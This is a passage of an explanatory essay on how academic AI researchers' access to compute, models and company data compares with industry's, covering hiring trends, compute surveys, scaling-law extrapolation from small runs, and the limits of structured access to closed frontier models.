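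*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave academia for industry. It also found that their later work tended to be less novel and less influential.

But moving to industry rarely means moving to a frontier lab. Akcigit and colleagues found that the increase came from young researchers joining companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, a group that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

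Hiring of new AI PhDs has also changed since Ahmed and co-authors wrote. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports, using a yearly survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, that companies hired 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024. Universities hired 79 in 2022 and 145 in 2024, so industry's share of those who took jobs in companies, universities or government fell from 77 percent to 65 percent.

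Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the story of a brain drain. It does for new graduates, but the survey figures don't cover professors who leave. They also don't show whether the extra 66 people preferred a university or couldn't find a company job. If they preferred a university, that would suggest academic AI research has become more attractive. If companies stopped increasing the number of new PhDs they hire, universities may have hired graduates that companies turned down.

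Some people work at both a university and a company. Before ChatGPT, companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta often let established professors keep a part-time university post, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Professors disagree about whether these arrangements have become rarer. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics earned a growing share of their income from second jobs after 2017, but their data don't settle what has happened since ChatGPT. A professor who spends two days a week at a frontier lab has more exposure to large models than most company researchers, yet a survey may still record that person as an academic.

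### What academics study instead

As models grew, universities' share of research fell mainly in the topics that needed the most compute. Besiroglu and colleagues measured this with about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale". When such words became 10 percent more common in a subfield, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73 percent on average, and by 2.76 percent in language modeling.

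Counting words is a crude way to measure compute. The list also includes "size", "days" and "expensive", which could appear in almost any abstract, although the result held up when the researchers tried other lists. Academics' share of papers on a topic may have fallen because more company researchers started working on it, even if academics wrote as many papers as before. Companies may also have chosen topics such as translation for their commercial value and only later begun to use heavy computing for them. The pattern is consistent with hardware costs pushing academics out, but it doesn't prove that they did.

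Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with over a billion parameters for 2022. Companies made 16 of them on their own, and academic institutions made one. The researchers also compared leading papers on language processing and found that company papers often dealt with engineering problems, such as splitting training across many chips or keeping a long run stable. Academic papers hardly mentioned these problems, which researchers have little reason to write about if they have never had a thousand chips.

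Many academics turned to models that companies had already trained. The best-known early case is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Training its larger versions from scratch could cost more than an academic project could afford, but a small group could download the model and adapt it to a new task or examine how it worked. So many groups did this that the work became known as BERTology.

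Besiroglu and colleagues searched NeurIPS papers for BERT and its close relatives, then kept those that studied or built on the model, excluding papers that used it only as a comparison for another model. The number of these papers more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3 percent of the conference's papers.

Three percent is a small share of NeurIPS papers, and because the conference grew in those years, BERT's share rose less than the number of BERT papers. The count also includes papers by company researchers. Still, the example shows that a single release can create a line of research that needs little hardware, and that companies influence what academics study by choosing which models to release.

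Companies now share many of their models on more restrictive terms. In 2025, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, which lets customers send inputs to a model and receive its outputs without downloading it. This was the most common form of release. The second most common was a full release of the parameters without restrictions on use, so academics still have recent models to study. But developers released open-source training code for only four of the 95 models and withheld the code for 80. Researchers who download a model without its training code can test it but can't see how it was made.

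Company researchers were less open than academics even when they published papers. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that about 81 percent of purely academic teams released their code. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about 49 percent of purely company teams did. The size of the difference is uncertain because the sample is small, but its direction matches the newer figures.

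### Who still writes the papers

Universities still publish the most AI research. In 2024 they produced 68.1 percent of AI publications with a known affiliation, compared with 11.5 percent for companies, according to Stanford HAI. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected AI preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. The number they collected grew from 12,520 for 2021 to 44,832 for 2025, and academic institutions still supplied the most. They used a language model to sort the papers by affiliation, and it correctly sorted 87 of 100 sampled papers, so small differences in their data don't mean much.

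In a sample of about 9,000 papers with published code, *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) found that 79.5 percent came from universities and other public or nonprofit bodies, 5.1 percent from companies alone, and 15.5 percent from teams that mixed the two. Mixed teams therefore wrote a small share of all the papers but about three-quarters of those with a company author.

Maganur and Kejriwal nevertheless describe collaboration as suppressed, because they compare it with what would happen if authors teamed up at random. If one author in five worked for a company and every paper had five authors, about 67 percent of random teams would include both company authors and others. Actual collaboration is well below the random level in every major subfield they examined. This is unsurprising, since people mostly write papers with colleagues at their own workplace, but it means that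 only some academics gain insight into companies through joint work.

Houssard also found that mixed teams' topics resembled those of purely company teams much more than those of academic teams, and suggests that even one company author shifts a project toward industry's interests. Another possible explanation is that companies join only projects that already interest them.

Liang and colleagues found that academic AI conference papers were more novel than industry papers but less likely to be highly cited. They measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of earlier work in a paper's references were. In 2020, the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper. Unusual references are only a rough sign of an original idea, but the difference held after the researchers accounted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Industry papers from 2015 were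 about 74 percent more likely than academic ones to be among the most cited tenth five years later.

Liang and colleagues also found that industry teams disproportionately cited other industry teams, while academic teams cited industry and academic work more evenly. This suggests that academics were reading what companies published, which is some evidence against a simple version of the exposure explanation. If academics knew less about scaling, the knowledge they lacked was more likely to be in work that companies did not publish.

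That unpublished part may be growing. Companies alone wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024, even as they built nearly all the notable models. This drop would be expected if companies were publishing less of their best work, but some of it may come from how Stanford HAI classifies papers with authors from several sectors. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one of them also had authors from outside industry. Citations to recent papers are also still accumulating.

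## Do academic researchers say that computing power holds them back?

Many academic researchers say that computing power holds them back, but in a 2022 survey of US researchers, a lack of data or skilled people stopped projects more often than a lack of computing power did. University and company researchers also gave similar answers to several questions about computing power, which is surprising because the largest companies have much more of it.

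### What the CSET survey found

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, reported the results in *Resource Democratization* (2024). To find respondents, they collected the email addresses of 27,172 people with a US affiliation who had published in at least one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021. Most people who publish there are academics, so the researchers added 3,894 addresses of company staff they found through LinkedIn, who either had job titles such as machine learning engineer or were technical staff at 46 AI startups.

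The survey was completed by 410 people, and another 123 answered part of it. Of those who completed it, 274 (67 percent) worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government. If CSET wrote to every address, fewer than 2 percent of people responded, and those who did may have had stronger views on compute than those who didn't. CSET also gathered 47 responses through its own networks but left them out of the analysis. Including them would not have changed the main results, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an online collection of the survey materials.

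Survey respondents reported how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. They rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or researchers, and 43 percent had never rejected a project because of compute. But 76 percent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason, so a shortage of compute seems to make researchers scale back projects more often than drop them.

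Respondents also gave more weight to people than to compute in other answers. Ninety percent said talent and specialized knowledge were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth would first buy compute.

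Respondents may still have lacked compute. When asked what the government should provide, 325 chose grants and 268 chose compute, ahead of data and technical staff. At least half the respondents therefore wanted public computing power, even if many would have preferred grants.

All these figures combine universities and companies. CSET also compared academic and industry researchers' most compute-intensive projects of the past five years. Academics had spent significantly less on compute, but the difference in GPU-hours was not statistically significant (p = .200). If the two sectors really used the same amount, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. This doesn't prove that they used equal amounts, since only 332 people reported GPU-hours and they chose from broad ranges.

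Academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it (p = .004). But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade. According to CSET's longer report on the survey, most academics didn't name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry.

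### Why similar GPU-hours can hide a large gap

A GPU-hour on a slow chip counts as much as one on a fast chip. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, takes about 30 days to train on eight RTX 3090s, which are desktop graphics cards, or 9 days on eight A100s, the data center chips that many companies were using in 2022. That is 5,760 GPU-hours on the desktop cards and 1,728 on the A100s, so an academic with the cheaper cards would report more than three times as many GPU-hours for the same model.

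Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that academics might use slower chips. They still preferred measuring computing use in GPU-hours rather than dollars, partly because more respondents could report GPU-hours. Also, people who use a machine their university has already paid for may report a cost of zero, and 82 percent of academics used machines on their own premises, compared with 52 percent of company researchers.

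The survey also provides little evidence about large models, because few respondents had trained one. CSET merged the two highest ranges, which covered everything above 50,000 GPU-hours, in part of its analysis because so few people chose them. Training GPT-3 on A100s would take about 700,000 GPU-hours at 40 percent utilization. The survey mostly compared ordinary academic and company projects, whereas the thousandfold hardware gap is between universities and frontier labs.

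Few of the 120 company respondents are likely to have worked at a frontier lab. Of these respondents, 84 worked at companies with more than 500 employees, but that category includes banks and retailers as well as Google. CSET did not report frontier labs separately.

Researchers also choose projects that fit the computing power they have. In the AIhub interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said they had expected much more concern about compute. They concluded that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that don't need much. One survey respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things."

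Complaints about compute are therefore a poor measure of how much scaling a researcher has seen, which is what matters for the exposure explanation. A professor whose topic needs four GPUs may feel no shortage and never run a scaling experiment. In the survey, the academics who used the most compute were the most worried about access to it, although they had probably seen more of scaling than their colleagues. Heavy users in general were also more likely to see compute as a driver of AI progress.

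### How much has changed since 2022?

CSET ran its survey in June and July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the respondents, 59 percent strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, but only 40 percent expected it to drive the next decade's. The figure for better algorithms rose from 31 percent for the past decade to 53 percent for the next.

Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's report, argued in an opinion piece for The Hill that policy should suit the whole AI field, "and not just to a few important but anomalous language models". That description fitted the field better in 2022 than it does now. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted papers on foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks. These made up about 2 percent of papers accepted at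 leading AI conferences in 2022 and about 35 percent in 2024. Many researchers have therefore moved toward the models that need the most compute to train, and some who felt no shortage in 2022 may feel one now.

Khandelwal and colleagues ran a more recent but much smaller survey. In April 2024, 50 academics from 35 institutions answered questions shared by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. About 60 percent were doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use them for weeks. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, and 85 percent had no budget for renting chips through the cloud. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs to become free.

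About two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 or lower out of 5. Khandelwal and colleagues interpreted this as dissatisfaction, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who are short of GPUs may have been more willing to answer. The result is also compatible with CSET's, because a researcher can be unhappy with the cluster and still find good data harder to get than computing power.

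Surveys from 2026 add little. Technopolis' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, a questionnaire for the UK government, asked for one reply per organization or research group. This suits an estimate of national demand but doesn't show how many individuals feel held back. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026), Allen and Taufer, professors at US universities, still relied on the 2024 survey of 50 academics for the number of GPUs a typical academic can use. They called for new surveys of the field.

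### What academics can train with four or eight GPUs

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested the common assumption that academics can't pre-train models, meaning train them from scratch on a large general dataset. They timed a few training steps on each machine, trying many combinations of software settings to find the fastest, and used the results to estimate how long a full run would take. The table shows their estimates, in days, for Pythia language models.

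| Parameters | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |
| Price of the machine in 2024 | about $13,000 | about $85,000 | about $250,000 |

Someone with four A100s for a few days could train only the smallest of these models. A group with the same chips for several weeks could train the one with a billion parameters. Training the four smallest models one after another would take 104 days, so a group could run a modest scaling experiment if it had the machine to itself for more than three months. Few academics have that much access, and only 17 percent of respondents said they ran pre-training experiments on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

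These times apply only if nothing goes wrong and the group already knows which design to train. In practice, researchers have to try several versions, and some runs fail.

Some of the shortage comes from a lack of expertise. With ordinary settings, training the billion-parameter model on four A100s would take 41 days. Khandelwal and colleagues cut that to 18 by choosing the right combination of existing techniques, and released their code so that others could do the same. A group in which no one knows these techniques would need more than twice as much hardware to finish as quickly. This fits CSET's finding that researchers highly value skilled people.

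### What published papers show about the two sectors

Hao and colleagues examined 6,517 foundation-model papers from 2022 to 2024, including some rejected by or withdrawn from the ICLR conference. In a late 2024 survey, they also asked 229 first authors what hardware they had used for 312 papers. The answers don't show whether the authors had wanted more hardware.

The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Hao and colleagues found no strong link between how much computing power a paper used and whether it came from a university or a company. GPU use differed more clearly by type of research, with pre-training papers using significantly more than the rest. Only 13 percent of the papers were about pre-training, while most studied how to adapt or use already trained models, which takes far less hardware.

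The sectors look similar partly because counting GPUs, as the CSET survey did, ignores differences in their speed. When Hao and colleagues measured computing power by total speed, companies dominated the top of the range. Papers with more computing power also tended to have more citations, and the correlation was stronger for speed than for the number of chips. Hao and colleagues reported a correlation with national funding too, but only about 15 percent of the papers gave details of their funders.

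The hardware data are also incomplete. Only 16.5 percent of papers gave the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the first author's answer for 140 papers. Of those first authors, 46 percent said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some had left experiments out of the final version.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences from 2020 to 2025. They measured computing power as the combined top speed of the largest set of GPUs each paper reported. Papers with a company author reported about 85 percent more computing power than other papers on the same topic from the same year and conference.

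This result is probably more reliable than the finding of no strong link, because it rests on over 5,000 papers that reported both the type and number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues classified each paper by its senior author alone, so they counted a professor's joint project with Google as academic. But 85 percent is much less than the fivefold difference at NeurIPS in 2021, and tiny compared with the gap between frontier labs and universities.

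The median computing power in Chen and colleagues' data grew almost fourteenfold in five years, to the equivalent of four A100s in 2025. But of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, only 11.7 percent used nine or more. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers increasingly use a company's model through an API and may report no hardware. The main constraints for these researchers are API fees and the company's terms of access.

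### Does important research need thousands of GPUs?

Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether limited computing power holds academics back. Bernardo Sabatini, who wants Harvard to buy a second cluster, says academia lacks long projects that use many GPUs. Allen and Taufer argue that the most significant research isn't always the most expensive, and that academics have often responded to tight limits with ideas that later worked at larger scale.

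They also worry that large national investments in AI will lead universities to concentrate on a few expensive topics and neglect small, exploratory projects. US computing departments already differ widely in how much they can spend. Among those that grant PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year surveyed, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. Researchers at poorer universities also get less help with grant applications, so they spend more of their own time on them, a problem that more GPUs would not fix.

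Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence for the view that small projects can matter. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the fifth that used the most computing power accounted for 84 to 90 percent of all computing power used each year, but only 27 to 32 percent of citations. Using ten times the computing power was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year. Differences in computing power explained less than half a percent of the variation in rank.

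But these figures cover only published research, so they miss projects that professors dropped because they lacked, for example, 1,000 GPUs. Chen and colleagues also left out company technical reports, where frontier labs describe many of their largest models. Their results show that an ordinary language-processing paper gains little from more hardware, but an experiment a thousand times larger could still produce findings that no ordinary paper can.

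Some academics think that having little compute hurts their chances of publishing. One respondent to the CSET survey complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more. Hao and colleagues found weak support for this at ICLR, where rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. They could not tell whether using fewer GPUs caused the rejections.

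The organizers of COLM, a conference on language modeling, ask reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large-scale compute. In their reviewer guide, which Hao and colleagues reproduce, they accept that some small-scale results will not hold at larger scale, but argue that others will and that the conference has to bet on them. Researchers can find out which results hold only by repeating the experiment on more hardware or testing the idea on a large model that somebody else has trained.

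## What can be learned about scaling without training a frontier model?

Researchers who can't afford to train a frontier model can still learn about scaling from small models and from models others have trained. How much they learn depends on what information they have access to.

| What a researcher sees | What it reveals about scaling | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | How the error fell at each model size, what data went in and which attempts failed | Staff of the organization that trained the model, and everyone else if it publishes the records |
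| The finished model's parameters | How the model works inside, its error on any text, and how it responds to further training | Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model |
| The model's behavior through a paid interface | What the model can do, but rarely its size or training compute | Anyone who can pay, once the company releases the model |
| Published results | Whatever the organization chose to report | Everyone |

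Most academics can study the leading closed models only through the paid interface and published results. They can examine the parameters of open-weight models, but the best of those are some months behind the leading closed models.

Paid access to a model is enough to correct a mistaken belief about what AI can do now. Someone who doubts that a language model can write a working program can test it in an afternoon. But users can't tell from a new model's better score why it improved. The company may have used more compute or found better data, and the difference matters for forecasting because one may run out before the other.

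### Extrapolating from small runs

The oldest substitute for a large training run is to train several small models, fit a scaling law to their errors and extend the curve. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a simple version, which depends only on training compute:

L = E + K/C^s

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the uncertainty in such a forecast grows with the logarithm of its distance from the small runs. L is the predicted error and E is the floor, as in the first section. C is compute, and K and the exponent s replace the separate constants for model size and data.

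Suppose a group's largest run is the billion-parameter model from the first section, which took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and reached an error of 2.530, or 0.713 above a floor of 1.817. The scaling law in that section implies an exponent of about 0.18, so with a thousand times the compute, the part above the floor would shrink to 0.713/1000^0.18, or 0.206, for a total error of 2.023. The table shows how this result changes if the true exponent is slightly different.

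| Increase in compute | Error if s = 0.20 | Error if s = 0.18 | Error if s = 0.16 | Increase actually needed to reach the middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.267 | 2.288 | 2.310 | 8 to 13 times |
| 100 times | 2.101 | 2.128 | 2.158 | 63 to 178 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.996 | 2.023 | 2.053 | about 500 to 2,400 times |

Getting the exponent wrong by 0.02 changes the forecast for a thousand times the compute by only about 0.03, or 1.5 percent. But the curve is so flat at that scale that a small difference in error corresponds to a large difference in compute. The group expects to need a thousand times the compute of its largest run, but it might really need 500 or 2,400 times.

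The example also assumes that the group knows the floor, which it would have to estimate. A curve with a floor of 1.6 and an exponent of 0.149 stays within 0.016 of the original curve across small runs from 1.2 × 10^18 to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. At a thousand times the compute of the largest of these runs, it gives an error of 1.931 instead of 2.023, and it reaches 2.023 at only about 200 times.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that matched each set at least as well as the one from the standard Chinchilla fitting procedure. When they extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same error. Better fitting would narrow these ranges, because the standard procedure often misses the best fit, but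 it wouldn't always remove them. On an artificial dataset, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

Small models also take more care to train than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one GPU. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each update to the parameters. With 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw an imprecise one, and with 256 they saw one that accurately predicted the error of a model with 268 million parameters. When they extrapolated to still larger models, small errors compounded, and repeated estimates of the floor, the error that would remain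 however large the model, varied widely.

A university group needs patience, skill and a suitable question more than it needs hardware. By Lourie and colleagues' figures, 256 runs at each of four sizes would take about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run. They used small runs to compare two positions for a standard transformer component, and the results favored the one that the field had taken nearly three years to settle on. Comparing two designs at sizes close to those tested is much safer than predicting the error of a model that uses thousands of times more compute.

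Even so, long extrapolations sometimes work. In 2026, the Marin Community, an open research project, published a set of models called Delphi and the recipe for training them. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the project's description of one of the models, the team registered a forecast of its largest model's final error before training it with 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the actual error, though the largest run used to make it took only about 1/300 as much compute.

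The Delphi team released its data, so others could check how much the forecasting method mattered. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs, based on 81 smaller ones. The Delphi team's forecasts were off by 0.018 on average, so its forecast for the largest model was more accurate than usual. A Chinchilla formula fitted to the same small runs was off by 0.149, which is most of the 0.18 improvement that the formula in the first section gives for a hundredfold increase in compute. A statistical correction to the fitted formula reduced the average error to 0.009, but its designers could already see the results, while the Delphi team had to commit to its forecasts in advance.

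A well-equipped academic could have made this forecast. The 81 smaller runs took at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP each, so all of them together would have taken at most about six weeks on the 16 GPUs that Harvard allows one user. Checking the forecast would have taken less than three days on the whole Kempner cluster. But Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as Delphi's largest run, and more than a million times as much as any of the runs behind the forecast. Successfully forecasting a run with 300 times the compute doesn't establish that the method would work for one with a million times the compute.

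Forecasting abilities takes another step because small models often score no better than chance on a hard test, which leaves no trend to extend. The Delphi team therefore forecasts the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which improves smoothly even while the score stays flat. It then uses other organizations' released models to estimate what score goes with that probability. Where scores rise steeply, a small error in the forecast probability becomes a large error in the predicted score. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests an alternative on the Delphi models. It gives small models hints so that they solve some problems, fits one scaling law to both compute and the amount of help, and uses that law to predict larger models' scores without hints.

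### Observational scaling laws

Another approach uses existing models instead of training new ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pointed out that few researchers can afford to train models at many sizes, but that companies and others had already released about a hundred models. But these models come from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, and the same compute produces a better model in one family than in another.

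Their method has four steps:

1. Collect scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The main analysis used 77 models from 21 families.
2. Combine the scores into a few measures of general ability. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so a single measure captured nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and three captured about 97 percent.
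3. Compare ability with compute inside each family. Ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the line differed from one family to the next.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts ability into a score on some harder task, using only the weaker models, and test it on the stronger ones.

With a single measure of ability, S, the last two steps amount to

S = u × log(C) + v

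score = 1/(1 + e^−(wS + k))

The numbers u and v belong to one family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. All families share w and k.

Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of 47 weaker models and predicted those of 30 stronger ones. They also published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up on tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that models seemed to gain the ability suddenly at a certain size. With enough models to compare, the jump looked like the steep part of a smooth curve. The researchers also used models that scored much lower to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

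The GPT-4 prediction used GPT-4's own scores on ordinary tests as its input, so it showed that someone who knows how a model does on easy tests can predict how it will do on harder ones. An academic forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet also needs to know its compute and its family's efficiency, and companies rarely publish either. The academic can assume that the next family will resemble the last, but the forecast may be wrong if it doesn't.

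*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the relationship between compute and scores stays the same over time. The Harvard and Stanford group collected scores for about 5,000 released models and tested some 2,000 more. For each amount of initial training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of models exceeded. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

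The boundary barely moved on four of the six tests. It kept rising in mathematics, so newer models got better results from the same compute. A forecaster who relied on an old boundary would have been about right on general knowledge and too pessimistic about mathematics. Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only where their compute overlapped, so these results don't show whether the curves hold for models larger than any in the data.

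Both methods take little compute. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough for many questions, and Zhang and colleagues could recover most of their boundaries with about a fifth of the testing.

### Open-weight models and saved checkpoints

A family of open-weight models trained the same way at different sizes is more useful for studying scaling than one very large model. Ruan and colleagues note that most open families have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable scaling law.

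A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved partway through training, so a single run can provide many points on a scaling curve. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected results for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. Including checkpoints made the forecasts substantially more accurate. The paper also found that model families often scale similarly enough that a researcher can sometimes train one small model and take the rest of the scaling law from other families. Forecasts were generally best when the models used were close in size to the model being predicted, which is a problem for researchers who have only small models.

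Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, was built partly for studying scaling. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with checkpoints for each. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits scaling laws to the five smallest and tests them on the rest. It also uses 245 runs from DeepMind's Chinchilla work. There, a law fitted to the models with up to 4 billion parameters predicted the error of nearly all the larger ones, missing by 1.34 percent on average, and a more flexible curve reduced that to 0.79 percent. But these runs are years old, and the largest are tiny by current standards.

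### What companies keep private

None of these substitutes reveals what data a closed model learned from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, without giving proportions. The omission matters for forecasting because, as Lourie and colleagues explain, models with the same error have the same abilities only if they learned from the same data. An academic who knows exactly how Delphi's error relates to its test scores can't assume that the relationship holds for Claude.

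Failed runs are also hard for outsiders to see. If a company tries ten ways to improve a model and publishes only the one that worked, readers will think progress was easier than it was. But some failures could be a reason for optimism, for example if engineers later traced them to a fixable bug, so hiding failures doesn't push every outsider's forecast in the same direction.

Large-scale reinforcement learning may be the most important gap. In this stage of training, companies let a model attempt tasks such as mathematics problems and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The Delphi models had no such training, and the scaling formula describes only initial training. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only gone through initial training were close to the best later versions on tests of knowledge, but far below them in mathematics and in following instructions.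 The compute used in initial training is therefore least informative about some of the abilities that have improved fastest. Outsiders can measure the finished model, but they can't see how its scores rose as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning, or whether the gains were slowing.

Companies also keep most of their internal testing private, and what they do publish can be impossible to check. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend. It attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up AI research, but said it was less confident in its overall conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. A professor who wants to know whether AI is starting to accelerate AI research would find the underlying evidence very valuable, but can read only Anthropic's account of it.

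### Results from models nobody outside can use

OpenAI published several mathematical results in 2026 before outsiders could use the models that produced them. In February it posted proof attempts for ten research-level problems (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In August it announced that an internal version of Astra, which it called "our next major model", had produced new results on ten problems (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

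Outsiders can judge a model's work unusually easily in mathematics, because anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model. Professors who read the October manuscripts could see what the model was capable of as soon as OpenAI published them, but the manuscripts don't show how it became capable or how much of the improvement came from scale. They are therefore better evidence that progress had been fast than that it would continue.

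It is also hard to judge a model's reliability from its successes unless the company reports how often it failed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that OpenAI's August announcement left out how many other problems it had tried without success. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced solutions or partial progress on roughly 9 percent of them. That is extraordinary for research mathematics, but it supports a different forecast than solving most of the problems would. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "The beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

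Claude Mythos Preview shows how long the wait for a model can be. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. On April 7, the company published the system card but decided against a general release, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It let partner organizations that maintain important software use the model, but only for cybersecurity. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

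An academic without special access therefore waited 15 weeks longer than Anthropic's staff to use a model of that class, but could read test results after six weeks. Anyone studying the restricted abilities had to wait longer, because Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's staff had presumably moved on to newer models by June, so outsiders would still have been behind once they got access.

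### Structured access and its limits

A company can give selected researchers more access to a closed model than ordinary customers get. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the general approach, in which a developer lets people interact with a system under controlled conditions, usually through the cloud, instead of giving them a copy. The aim is to allow safe uses while preventing dangerous ones. An ordinary paid interface is a loose form of structured access.

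Early programs differed widely in what they offered. Besiroglu and colleagues describe two that were open to academics and to people in government and civil society: OpenAI's program for GPT-3 and Meta's for OPT-175B, a language model of about the same size. OpenAI let researchers use GPT-3 through an interface, whereas Meta gave approved applicants the parameters of OPT-175B. Besiroglu and colleagues found no standard rules for such programs. They worried that a company choosing its own researchers might favor well-known institutions, and suggested that the US National AI Research Resource could set common terms.

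*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three things that an access program has to settle: how deeply researchers can examine the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper is about testing for dangerous abilities, but the same terms determine what outsiders could learn about scaling. A month with the full parameters is of limited use to a researcher who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the model. Depth of access is often the first problem in practice. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) concludes that the interfaces of the time were too shallow and inflexible for much of the research that outsiders wanted to do.

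Safety-testing programs are also poorly suited to scaling research. Before publishing the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, including government organizations, to test risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Such testers learn early how capable one finished model is. To learn how capability grew, they would need the earlier, smaller models trained by the same recipe and the amount of compute used for each. A company could offer academics a family of small closed models with full training records at little risk of misuse, but doing so would reveal its training recipe to competitors.

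### How much is lost, and how much is only delayed?

Most evidence about what finished models can do reaches academics within months. The 15-week delay for Mythos Preview is consistent with the "few months" that Narayanan and colleagues estimated for the insiders' advantage, and is shorter than the roughly seven months between GPT-4's main training and its release. The delay could grow if companies keep more of their strongest models for internal use. Academics would then depend on published results, which are good evidence of a model's ability to produce proofs but poor evidence of most other abilities.

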